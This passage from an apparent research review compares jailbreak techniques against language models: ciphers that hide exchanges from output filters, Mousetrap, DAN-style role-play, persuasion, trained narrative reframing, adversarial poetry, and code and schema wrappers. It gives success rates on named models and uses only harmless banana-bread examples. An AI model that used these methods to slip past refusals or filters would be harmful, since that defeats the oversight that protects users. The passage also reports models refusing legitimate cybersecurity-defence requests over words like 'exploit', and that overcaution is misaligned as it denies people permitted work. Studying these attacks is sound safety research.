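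Souly and colleagues linked unusual encodings to poor answers, which was a reason to discount ciphers even when they got past refusals. That reason is now much weaker for short questions put to the strongest models. However, all of the newer evidence comes from one family of models and relies on the assumption that encoding would reduce the quality of answers to harmful questions as much as it does for harmless ones.

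### Why experts use ciphers

In the MLCommons benchmark, encodings scored at most four points above the baseline, but experienced attackers consider ciphers worth the effort. Of the twenty jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues credit to the bug bounty or red-teaming organisations, fourteen use ciphers, as do five of the eight from other sources. These counts don't measure how often experts choose ciphers, because the researchers selected the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of techniques.

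This is probably because the experts faced a different obstacle. MLCommons sent its prompts to models alone, whereas a deployed service may add a filter that checks the prompt and the answer and blocks harmful exchanges. Role-play can get the model to comply, but it usually leaves the request and the answer in plain language, where the filter can detect them. A cipher can hide both if the model can decode it and the filter can't. More encodings will meet that condition if models' decoding ability improves faster than filters'.

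Zhu and colleagues tested this on three Claude models protected by Anthropic's filter, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of exchanges past the filter, but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. An exchange could also pass because the model misread the request and wrote something harmless, so these percentages are not success rates. Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past the filter. The best result came from an optimised string, which evaded the filter at least 92% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

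Experts can also tailor the attack to a particular model. Some models in the MLCommons test may have been unable to decode the prompts, but a bug-bounty participant attacks one capable model and can adjust the cipher until the model decodes it correctly.

Eight of the experts' fourteen jailbreaks also add a persona or a prompt injection to the cipher, as CipherChat added a role. Their success therefore can't be credited to the encoding alone, and a benchmark that tests an encoding by itself may miss what makes these combinations work.

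### GPT-OSS-120B

The strongest exception to the generally weak results for encodings is an attack called Mousetrap, which hides the request and makes the model rebuild it in several steps. When Fang and colleagues ran their thirty attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests. The average success rate across all thirty was 9.13%. Fifteen attacks never worked, and only five reached 20%. The next most successful attack, which presents the request as part of a crime report, reached 51.1%. Without these two, the average would be about 5%.

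Mousetrap guides the model through reconstructing the request, so the model needs less ability than if it had to recognise an encoding by itself. GPT-OSS-120B evidently could follow the steps, and its refusal training did not reliably stop it from answering the request it had rebuilt. Other disguises failed completely against GPT-OSS-120B, including one that mixes the harmful request with another task and succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1.

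Mousetrap tries several random variants, so its 82% is not a single-try rate. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have overrated an attack of this kind, as GPT-4 did in the test by Liu and colleagues. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap, because other attacks in the collection also had several tries and GPT-4o judged them all.

A small benchmark could easily have missed this weakness. MLCommons tested GPT-OSS-120B with eleven attacks, which raised its rate of harmful answers by only 3.3 points.

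## Role-play, fiction, persuasion and verse

Unlike a cipher, which hides the request until the model decodes it, rewording usually leaves the request readable. A reworded prompt therefore has to make the model less likely to refuse. It can try to do this by assigning the model a role, putting the harmful content in a story, giving a reason to answer, or changing only the style.

| What changes | Harmless example | What competes with refusal | How the attack can fail |
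|---|---|---|---|
| Role | You are a baker who keeps no secrets. How do I bake banana bread? | Staying in character | The model recognises the persona and refuses, or plays the part without giving the recipe |
| Story | Write a scene in which a baker teaches an apprentice to bake banana bread. | Finishing the story and making it realistic | The characters bake, but nobody explains how |
| Reason | I cook for a school and need a reliable recipe. How do I bake banana bread? | Helping with an apparently legitimate purpose | The model doubts the reason, or refuses whatever the purpose |
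| Style | Brown moons lie soft inside a bowl of clay. / Tell how they rise as bread by close of day. | Nothing explicit, but the text looks unlike an ordinary harmful request | The model sees through the imagery, or misses the request and answers something else |

Many attacks mix these changes, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters.

### Early attacks and the models that came after them

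The best-known early jailbreaks assigned the model a role. Prompts called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, asked it to play an AI without restrictions. The instruction to stay in character conflicts with the model's refusal training, but the prompt gives no reason why a harmful answer would be acceptable. Xu and colleagues note that even simple role-play of this kind could jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepInception, a 2023 attack that wraps the request in layers of fictional scenes and tells the model to continue them. A harmless version might be a novel about a baker who dreams of a cook explaining how to make banana bread. Each layer puts more distance between the user and the recipe, but the model can always continue the story without giving the recipe.

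ReNeLLM, the nested rewriting attack that ranked first in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, also dates from 2023. A helper model rewords the request and places it inside an apparently ordinary task, such as writing code. If the target refuses, the attack can try another version. The attack needs a task that the target would normally complete, but it doesn't need a plot or character.

Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) followed in 2024. A language model rewrites the request using persuasion techniques that people use on each other, such as appeals to authority, evidence or sympathy. PAP doesn't use the target model's replies, so an attacker can write all the prompts in advance.

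Xu and colleagues tested both methods on ten models. They also tested an attack that varies ready-made jailbreak templates, which include persona prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Model | Year | Ready-made templates | PAP | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 83.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
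| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 23.0 | 39.0 | 66.0 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 88.5 | 63.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 15.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 64.0 | 33.5 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

Templates almost always worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost never on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But newer models were not always more resistant. Templates still worked for more than half of the requests to two of the 2025 models, and persuasion worked slightly more often on Qwen3-235B than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. ReNeLLM kept most of its success even on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although automatic judges tend to overrate its answers. Its 0% success rate on Qwen2.5-Max is the odd result that disappeared with the second set of requests.

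Later Claude models seem to refuse familiar role-play. In Franco's test of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the six fixed templates, including a DAN-style prompt, almost never worked. Role-play and templates still work on other models, reaching 35.7% in the MLCommons benchmark.

### When a reason helps

Persuasion's success rate on the newer Claude models varies by topic. On Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewording succeeded on 15.7% of Franco's requests about criminal and economic harms and 1.2% of those about cybersecurity. On Opus 4.8, it succeeded more often on cybersecurity (7.0%) than on criminal and economic harms (4.9%). On Fable 5, the success rate was below 1% for every topic.

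Franco suggests that Fable 5.1 complies when a request has a plausible professional purpose, such as modelling fraud for a compliance team or writing a violent scene for a novel. The pattern fits this explanation, but the study did not compare plausible and implausible purposes for the same requests.

A model can also reject the reason offered for a request and still give the harmful answer. Franco read a random sample of successful persuasion attempts on Fable 5.1 and found that roughly a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then gave the harmful content anyway, for example as a list of manipulation tactics to recognise. Anyone who judged these replies by their first lines would have counted them as refusals.

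Not every persuasion technique that works on people also works on models. In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with making the small request directly. On six models, the technique raised compliance by 20.5 percentage points when the answer would be inert, such as a one-word verdict, but lowered it by 11.7 points when the answer would be something the user could act on.

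Those figures rest on one answer for each combination of model and request, so they show the direction of the effect but are not a reliable measure of its size. A larger comparison of inert requests found a gain of only 6.4 points, which could be due to chance. Requests for usable content, the kind of content most jailbreaks are meant to obtain, showed no gain on any model. One possible reason is that the large opening request reveals what the user wants.

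### Training a model to write the stories

A story's success depends on how well it suits the request and the target. In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to turn harmful requests into narrative prompts. The training data paired each of 529 requests with a reframing that had worked on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Ntais then tested the trained model on 200 AdvBench requests that were not in the training data, with one prompt for each.

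| Prompt sent to GPT-OSS-20B | ASR per request (%) |
|---|---|
| The plain request | 1.5 |
| A reframing by Llama 3 8B, without special training | 12.0 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks from earlier papers | 45.2 |
| A reframing by the trained model | 81.0 |

The gap between 12.0% and 81.0% shows that asking just any model for a fictional version is not enough. But the result doesn't show that the trained model writes better jailbreaks than people do. It learned from examples that Ntais selected by testing them on GPT-OSS-20B, often after several revisions, so its single try at test time benefited from many earlier tries against the same target. The hand-written prompts had no such advantage, and because they were published, OpenAI may have had a chance to train against them.

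The same 200 prompts also worked on models that had not been used in the selection, succeeding on 79.5% of requests to Llama 3, 66.5% to GPT-4 and 33.0% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ntais does not report plain-request baselines for these three. The Llama 3 figure includes answers that a separate filter deleted after the model wrote them. Ntais counted these because an attacker might read the text as it appears, but a user who saw only the final message would have seen a refusal.

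Some of the prompts ask for a scene in a thriller, and others ask for a working component of a video game or for material that a teacher could use in a security course. Teaching a security course is a reason to answer the request, but a thriller mostly gives the model a reason to make its answer realistic. Ntais does not give separate success rates for the three patterns, so we can't tell from the test which one works best.

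The prompts also worked better for some harms than for others. On GPT-OSS-20B, they succeeded on 93.1% of requests about cybersecurity and 55.6% of those about physical harm. On GPT-4, they succeeded on only 50.0% of cybersecurity requests, mostly because the model's code lacked the detail needed for real use, not because it refused.

According to the methods section, people judged every answer first and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the roughly 15% they found unclear. But elsewhere the paper describes automatic scoring that people checked afterwards. Either way, judging error is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.5% to 81.0%.

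### Tone of voice

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven styles, such as frightened, flattering and angry, while keeping their content almost the same. They tested two sets of rewrites on sixteen models, one made with fixed templates and a more natural one written by GPT-4.1. The largest rise was on Llama-3.2-3B, where the success rate on HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% with the plain wording to 64.5% with the natural rewrites.

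That comparison appears to count a restyled request as a success if any of its eleven versions worked, while the plain request got only one attempt. The natural rewrites had an average success rate of about 36% across the sixteen models, but no single style exceeded 13.8% on HarmBench. Both figures make sense only if successes were counted this way.

The rates for single styles give a fairer comparison. The average for the plain HarmBench requests was 10.4%.

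| Style | ASR on HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8 |
| Fearful | 13.2 |
| Compassionate | 12.2 |
| Sad | 9.8 |
| Polite | 7.8 |
| Flattering | 7.3 |
| Desperate | 4.7 |
| Angry | 4.4 |
| Threatening | 2.8 |
| Scolding | 2.7 |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3 |

Only three of the eleven styles beat the plain wording, and by less than four points. The hostile styles did much worse than the plain wording. These averages may combine the fixed templates with the natural rewrites, which generally did better, so the averages may understate how effective a well-written frightened request can be.

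The three most successful styles also imply something about the speaker's motive. Someone who sounds curious seems to want to learn, and someone who sounds frightened seems to want protection, so both tones suggest a harmless motive without stating one. An angry or threatening tone suggests a harmful one.

Changing the tone also changes which requests succeed. In their fearful form, 13.2% of requests worked. This total consists of 9.7% that had failed in their plain form and 3.5% that worked in both. Since 10.4% worked in plain form, the fearful version seems to have lost about two-thirds of the plain successes while gaining a larger number of new ones. An attacker who tries all eleven styles benefits from each style's new successes and can ignore the requests it fails on.

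GPT-4.1 both wrote the natural rewrites and judged the answers. Panda and Rai checked its verdicts against human labels on 400 answers, all of them replies to unstyled requests, so its accuracy on replies to styled requests is uncertain.

### Adversarial poetry

Writing a harmful request as a poem can get a model to answer it without giving the model a role or an explicit reason to do so. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested this on 25 models from nine companies. They began with twenty hand-written poems in English and Italian about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Each poem describes a short scene in metaphors and ends with an explicit instruction. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems.

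The paper gives no results for the same twenty requests in prose, so the 62% has no baseline. A second test, which does have one, used 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. The team had DeepSeek-R1 turn each request into verse, giving it five of the hand-written poems as examples of style and telling it to keep the meaning and add no harmful detail.

The rate of unsafe responses rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. Each model received each prompt once, so extra tries cannot explain the 35-point rise. The rate rose for all twelve kinds of harm in the benchmark, by between 24.6 points for sexual content and 44.7 for privacy.

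The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for each company's models. The last column averages the published rates for individual models.

| Company | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse | Twenty hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90 | 72.04 | 91.7 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89 | 70.65 | 86.7 |
| Google | 8.86 | 65.76 | 88.3 |
| Qwen | 6.32 | 62.20 | 80.0 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05 | 52.20 | 75.0 |
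| Meta | 8.32 | 46.51 | 70.0 |
| xAI | 11.88 | 34.99 | 40.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 8.71 | 26.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | 5.24 | 30.0 |

On the converted requests, verse raised the attack success rate by at least 23 percentage points for seven of the companies, but by only 7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it lowered the rate from 2.27% to 0.60%. The effect ranges from very large to none, although the paper's title calls the attack universal.

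The hand-written poems succeeded more often on every company's models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI's average combines success rates of 50% and 65% on its two open-weight models with rates of 10% or less on the three versions of GPT-5. Skilled writing may explain the hand-written poems' advantage, but they also carried different requests, so comparing the two sets doesn't show how much a human poet helps.

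The abstract's claim that verse raised success rates "up to 18 times" roughly matches Qwen3-Max's increase from 2.93% to 55.44%. Such ratios depend heavily on the baseline. GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose about elevenfold, but it gave unsafe answers to only 8.94% of the requests in verse.

#### Model size

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models resisted better than larger ones from the same company, but this holds for GPT-5 and not for some other families. GPT-5 nano gave unsafe answers to 1.47% of the requests in verse, GPT-5 mini to 3.73% and the full model to 6.14%. In the GPT-OSS family, the rate was 23.26% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 8.94% for the 120-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-32B also had a higher rate than the larger Qwen3-Max, and the three Gemini 2.5 models were within two percentage points of one another.

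The proposed explanations for the GPT-5 pattern resemble the capability-threshold explanation for ciphers. A small model may not work out what the metaphors refer to, or it may refuse because the text is strange. Bisconti and colleagues did not test whether the models understood the poems, so a low attack success rate could reflect either good refusal training or a failure to understand them.

#### How the answers were judged

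Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the 25 target models, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the verse. Five people labelled 600 answers to check the judges, and the paper reports strong agreement without giving a figure. Those 600 were roughly 1% of the about 60,000 answers, although the introduction mentions 5%.

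Under the paper's criteria, an answer is unsafe if it engages compliantly with a harmful request, even if it contains no instructions or technical detail. A model that agreed and then wrote something vague could therefore have counted as jailbroken, whereas StrongREJECT would give such an answer a low score. The same judges applied the same criteria to prose and verse, so their mistakes could explain the whole 35-point gap only if they were much more common for one than for the other. The paper doesn't report the separate error rates needed to check this.

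Converting the requests to verse may also have changed some of them. The team checked that each poem stayed in the same category of harm as the original request and discarded fewer than 1%, but this check could miss poems that were milder or vaguer than the original.

### Replies and a follow-up

Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, accepts that the effect is large but questions what caused it. The poetry study does not vary metre, rhyme or line breaks, so it cannot show whether verse matters or whether any complex and unfamiliar text would work as well. Queiroz also objects that language models both wrote most of the poems and judged the answers, and that outsiders can't check the poems because the team withheld them for safety. Queiroz reports no new experiments. He also complains that the study lacks results by model and type of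 harm, but its January 2026 version has both.

Queiroz proposes testing experimental prose, with broken syntax and digressions but no lines of verse. If such prose worked as well as the poems, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. Queiroz also wants tests in Portuguese, since the effect may depend on a language's grammar and poetic traditions.

In January 2026, most of the poetry team published an attack that uses stories. Bisconti and colleagues wrote forty cyberpunk tales containing harmful content, then asked models to analyse each tale with the categories that the folklorist Vladimir Propp devised for Russian folktales. The average success rate was 71.3% across the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro. Against GPT-5, the success rate rose from 10% with the hand-written poems to 43% with the tales, and against Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 10% to 33%. Model size had no clear effect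 on the tales' success rate.

The follow-up supports the idea that literary analysis can distract a model from refusing, but it has weaker controls than the poetry study. Its hypothesis was that analysing a tale works better than asking directly or through ordinary fiction, but it reports no results for either alternative. In some of its tables the 71.3% covers all forty tales, and in others only the ten most successful ones. If it covers only those ten, the average for all forty would be lower.

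It is also unclear how much the attacker gains, because the published results don't separate what the model added from what it repeated. The tales already contain the beginnings of a harmful procedure, which the model is asked to extract and elaborate. A judge will count an answer with instructions as a success even if most of those instructions came from the prompt.

### Verse, plain paraphrase and the past tense

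If any departure from the usual wording could jailbreak a model, a plain paraphrase should work too. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, with 370 harmful requests and five models. They paraphrased each request by machine-translating it into a language distant from English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one as an indirect or hypothetical question, along the lines of "How might someone go about baking banana bread?"

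On average, the models gave harmful answers to 12.4% of the plain requests, 11.1% of the paraphrases and 7.9% of the indirect questions. The poetry study included two of the same models, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the change from each study's own baseline, in percentage points.

| Rewording | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | −1.9 | −0.6 |
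| Indirect question | −4.3 | −7.6 |
| Verse | +58.0 | +56.6 |

The studies used different requests, and Zhou and colleagues applied a stricter standard: an answer had to contain useful harmful content within 256 tokens. That could shrink an effect but would be unlikely to turn a rise of more than fifty points into a small fall, so verse has an effect on these models that ordinary rewording doesn't.

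A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the plain requests and 61.6% of the indirect questions, but its rate of harmful answers was half as high for the indirect questions. This is partly because models often answer abstract questions in abstract terms. The judge also found that only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the original intent, compared with 91.9% of the paraphrases.

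Paraphrasing still helps an attacker who can try several versions. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests drew a safe answer in their plain form but a harmful one in at least one of four other forms: the paraphrase, the indirect question, a Chinese translation and a mixture of English and Chinese. Chance variation is an unlikely cause, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the plain requests five times each to two of the models, with output settings that minimise randomness, no answer changed from safe to harmful. As with tone, each rewording makes some requests succeed and others fail, so the average success rate barely changes.

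Past-tense rewriting falls between paraphrase and verse. "How did people bake banana bread?" uses ordinary words and offers no justification, but it sounds like a question about history rather than a request for help. A full answer would still contain the recipe. Tense changes are among the linguistic reframing attacks that averaged 39.3% in the test by Fang and colleagues. That is far higher than what Zhou and colleagues found for paraphrase, but the average also covers other kinds of reframing and includes only attacks with a record of success.

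An attack can succeed without an explicit justification, because verse raised success rates sharply on most models without one. A justification is also not always enough, since persuasion almost never worked on Fable 5. Unusual style may not fully explain why verse works, because the poems also replace direct language with metaphor and often set a small scene.

Removing direct language from a request could matter a great deal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations in which participants in an authorised cybersecurity defence competition asked models for help. The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. Explicit authorisation did not remove the difference. The requests were legitimate, so the result concerns unnecessary refusals rather than jailbreaks, but it suggests that particular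 words can affect whether a model refuses more than a stated reason does.

If the same is true of harmful requests, a poem that keeps the direct words should fail more often than one that replaces them with images. Prose with the same images should then work almost as well as verse. Bisconti and colleagues list figurative language, metre, unusual vocabulary and narrative framing as possible causes, but their experiments changed all four together.

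## Code, forms and other structured wrappers

A structured wrapper differs from a poem in that it changes what the model has to produce rather than how the request sounds. On a recipe card for banana bread, for example, the most likely text after "Method:" is the instructions for making it.

Besides asking the model to complete a document, an attacker can ask it to translate a program that describes the recipe into another programming language, or to analyse a database query by listing the recipes it would return.

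*StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) and *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argue that the format matters because refusal training uses mostly ordinary language and carries over poorly to code, tables and queries. *StructuralSleight* adds that the instruction to complete the template competes with the training to refuse. Both explanations could apply even when the harmful request stays in plain words.

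### Formats in the prompt and formats enforced on the answer

A form in a prompt is only text, so the model can ignore the blanks and refuse in a normal sentence. But developers can enforce a format on the answer by using the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields the answer must contain. The provider then converts the schema into a grammar that limits which tokens the model can choose at each step (*ExtractBench*, 2026).

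The model can't write a refusal if the grammar doesn't allow one. But it can still refuse if the schema has a free-text field called "method", by putting "I can't help with that" in the field. Enforcing a schema guarantees only the layout, so a completed form isn't necessarily a useful answer. In tests of extracting information from documents, *ExtractBench* found that accuracy can fall even when the output fits the schema.

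Enforced schemas can make an attack much stronger. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.2% of AdvBench requests when they were put plainly, and to 100% when an attack placed them, still readable, in the schema. The schema also dictated part of the answer, which an ordinary form in a prompt can't do, so we can learn little from this result about how well forms work when the model is free to ignore them.

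### Do structure and character changes add up?

Li and colleagues tested twelve text structures, including trees, flowcharts, tables and code, on the 520 AdvBench requests. Each template stated the harmful request and left gaps for the model to fill. Using structure alone, the twelve templates averaged a 67.1% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the averages for five other models ranged from 0.4% to 15.5%.

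Success rates varied widely with the structure used. On Llama 3 70B, a template written as Python code succeeded on 29.4% of requests, and none of the other eleven exceeded 6%. On GPT-4o, a graph written out as text succeeded on 37.7%, while the XML template never worked.

The researchers then took the best template from each of four groups and combined each with five ways of altering the request's characters. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded. The averages are for the four templates alone and for all twenty combinations.

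| Model | Best structure alone | Best structure with altered characters | Average, structure alone | Average, with altered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.1 | 60.2 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.7 | 94.6 | 22.4 | 55.6 |
| Claude 2.0 | 17.5 | 95.6 | 11.1 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.7 | 82.3 | 0.9 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.4 | 92.3 | 10.3 | 25.3 |

The results for the best combinations are biased upward because they were selected as the best of twenty. But the averages also more than doubled on every model, and that selection can't explain the increase.

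On GPT-4o, structure alone reached a success rate of 37.7% and altered characters alone reached 7.5%, but the best combination reached 94.6%, more than double the sum of the two. Li and colleagues suggest that the structure gives the model a task to complete while the altered characters make the harmful request harder to recognise.

All five character changes were closer to ciphers than to misspellings, and the prompts included worked examples to help the model decode them, so this doesn't show that typos would strengthen a form. The results also varied as one would expect of ciphers. One encoding worked on at least 78% of requests to Claude 2.0, whatever the structure, but on fewer than 2% of those to Claude 3 Opus. Another cut the graph template's success rate on GPT-4o from 37.7% to 4.8%. The study doesn't report how often the models decoded the text, so some of the low rates may be due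 to models misreading requests rather than refusing them.

Adding a third layer, a series of harmless tasks with the harmful one at the end, usually made the attack less successful. With this layer, the success rate was 91.0% on GPT-4o, 54.0% on GPT-4, 46.0% on Llama 3 70B, 20.4% on Claude 3 Opus and 17.9% on Claude 2.0. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the complexity of the prompts. A simpler explanation for the two Claude models is that the extra layer may have made the attack easier to recognise, since they refused most prompts that combined the series of tasks with a structure but no encoding.

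GPT-4o judged the answers. Using the same scoring instructions, it had agreed with human labels on 87.5% of 520 answers to the most complex prompts. Judging errors therefore probably affect the smaller differences but not the largest.

Later wrappers depended less on other methods. Yoosuf and colleagues report success rates close to 90% for their simplest structured attacks, even on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and over 96% when they added changes such as encoding or role-play. The 96% figure comes from an adaptive attack that could choose among combinations, so it doesn't measure the effect of altered characters alone.

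### Code against character noise

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a code-completion attack with random character noise under the same conditions. They sent each of 100 HarmBench requests to three small open-weight models 100 times in each form, and GPT-5 mini judged every answer. The noise changed on each try, but the code prompt stayed the same, so only the model's output varied.

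| Model | Code, one try (%) | Noise, one try (%) | Code, 100 tries (%) | Noise, 100 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 11.3 | 95 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 17.4 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.7 | 4.3 | 97 | 62 |

With one try, code succeeded between three and twelve times as often as noise. After 100 tries, the gap had almost closed on Llama and Qwen but was still 35 percentage points on Gemma. A typical successful request needed fewer than two tries with code and at least eleven with noise, a difference that the 100-try results for Llama and Qwen would not show on their own.

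The code attack tests more than format, because the model also has to reassemble the request from separate words. It is still easier to follow than most ciphers because the words stay intact.

Xu and colleagues tested a code-completion attack that also succeeded more often than noise on all ten of their models, with success rates from 28.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 80.0% on Qwen3-235B. Its success rate varied less across models than that of almost any other attack in the comparison. It worked on 33.0% of requests to o1-mini and 40.0% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two models with the lowest average success rates.

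### Which part of a code attack matters

*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested four code-based attacks on the same models and found that their success rates differed widely. CodeAttack asks the model to complete a program, EquaCode adds an equation, and CodeChameleon also encrypts the request. In the newest attack, also called CodeMimicry, another model writes a program for each request and can revise it after a failure, for up to five tries. The table gives the percentage of fifty AdvBench requests that succeeded.

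| Model | CodeAttack | EquaCode | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 82 | 94 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 chat | 6 | 84 | 94 | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 24 | 70 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 70 | 48 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 88 | 80 | 98 |

A model can resist one kind of code prompt and answer another. GPT-5 chat complied with 6% of requests under CodeAttack and 94% under CodeChameleon. CodeAttack's fixed form may now be easy to recognise, like old role-play templates. CodeMimicry's lead comes partly from its extra tries, though its first prompt alone succeeded 75.5% of the time on average. GPT-5 chat also judged the answers and guided the revisions, so some final prompts may have produced answers that satisfied the judge more than they would a human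 reader.

Much of CodeMimicry's success on GPT-4o came from the ordinary language around the code. The attack's success rate was 90% with its full instructions but 36% with the code alone. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered the rate to 72%, and removing only the wording that discouraged refusal lowered it to 32%.

Ordinary language inside the code mattered too. When Liang and colleagues removed the comments, the notes programmers write for human readers, CodeMimicry's success rate fell from 90–98% to 20–26% on three models. This doesn't prove that comments weaken refusal, because without them the prompt may no longer make clear what the missing code should do.

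The choice of programming language made almost no difference on Llama 3.3 70B, where Python, Julia, Go and Java versions all succeeded on 96% or 98% of requests. The task made a modest difference in *RedTWIZ* (2025), which tested conversations about harmful code. Asking the model to complete code worked more often than asking it to translate code on Llama 3.1 8B (86.5% against 71.0%) and Amazon Nova Pro (92.0% against 85.0%), but slightly less often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.0% against 34.0%). A successful translation may also give an attacker less, since the original program already contains most of the harmful content.

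### Why GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B differ

Structured wrappers had average success rates of 32.8% in the MLCommons benchmark and 66.0% in Jailbreak Foundry, but results can vary widely between models, even from the same company. Fang and colleagues found that formal wrappers succeeded on 65.2% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% of requests to its GPT-OSS-120B. Obfuscation succeeded on 26.0% of requests to GPT-5.1.

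On GPT-5.1, the gap between the formal attacks and most obfuscation attacks is wider than the class averages indicate. Two variants of one obfuscation attack reached 90% and 94%, so the other nine must have averaged about 11%. However, the formal class contains only three attacks, and one of them, which runs over several turns, reached 78%. The two single-turn wrappers therefore averaged about 59%.

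Fang and colleagues tentatively suggest that training commercial assistants to handle code, queries and specifications reliably may make them more willing to complete harmful requests written in those forms. They also suggest that developers of a research-oriented model such as GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, can tune it to refuse more readily when a template looks suspicious.

The other studies only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4 are both commercial assistants, yet they resisted CodeAttack better than the open-weight Llama models did. Yoosuf and colleagues found that formats newly invented by a language model worked on up to 97% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those exact formats can't have been in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data, so if its training for structured work made it vulnerable, the effect must extend well beyond familiar kinds of document.

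GPT-OSS-120B doesn't resist every attack that involves structure. The crime-report attack, which worked on about half of requests to this model, often demands an answer in JSON, a standard data format. Fang and colleagues count this attack as a contextual wrapper, so it doesn't affect the 2.1% average. With an attack that used an enforced schema, Zhang, Li and colleagues got harmful answers to 89% to 97% of requests to the same model, even when a filter checked the schema. That attack also hid the request, and the model was already known to be vulnerable to hidden requests, so the schema may not have been the main cause.

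A simple first test would be to send both models harmless requests in the same wrappers. If GPT-OSS-120B is more cautious about these templates, it should refuse the harmless versions more often than GPT-5.1 does. If it tries to complete them but fails, poor handling of the format would better explain its low attack success rate. If it completes them correctly, its refusal training probably distinguishes harmful from harmless content in these formats.

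A test of the effect of training would need two copies of a model with identical refusal training, one of which also gets extra practice with code and forms. If the explanation is right, the extra practice should raise the success rate of structured wrappers more than the baseline. A third copy could get the same practice plus examples of refusing harmful requests in those formats. If it resisted the wrappers and still completed harmless forms, the vulnerability would come from a gap in refusal training, which developers could close without making the model worse at structured work.

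## Why refusals survive typos better than new settings

Models refuse a harmful request with typos almost as reliably as one without, but many answer when the request comes in a role-play, a poem or a form. There are four main explanations. A model may recover the original words from the typos and then refuse as usual. A new setting may give the model a task that conflicts with refusing. Refusal training may cover fewer kinds of text than the model can understand. And refusal may depend partly on particular words, which are still recognizable when misspelled but may be missing from a reworded request. These explanations overlap, but they predict that different prompts will work.

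### Reading through typos

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. If models recover the intended word from a misspelling, the numbers for "braed" should come to resemble those for "bread" over successive layers.

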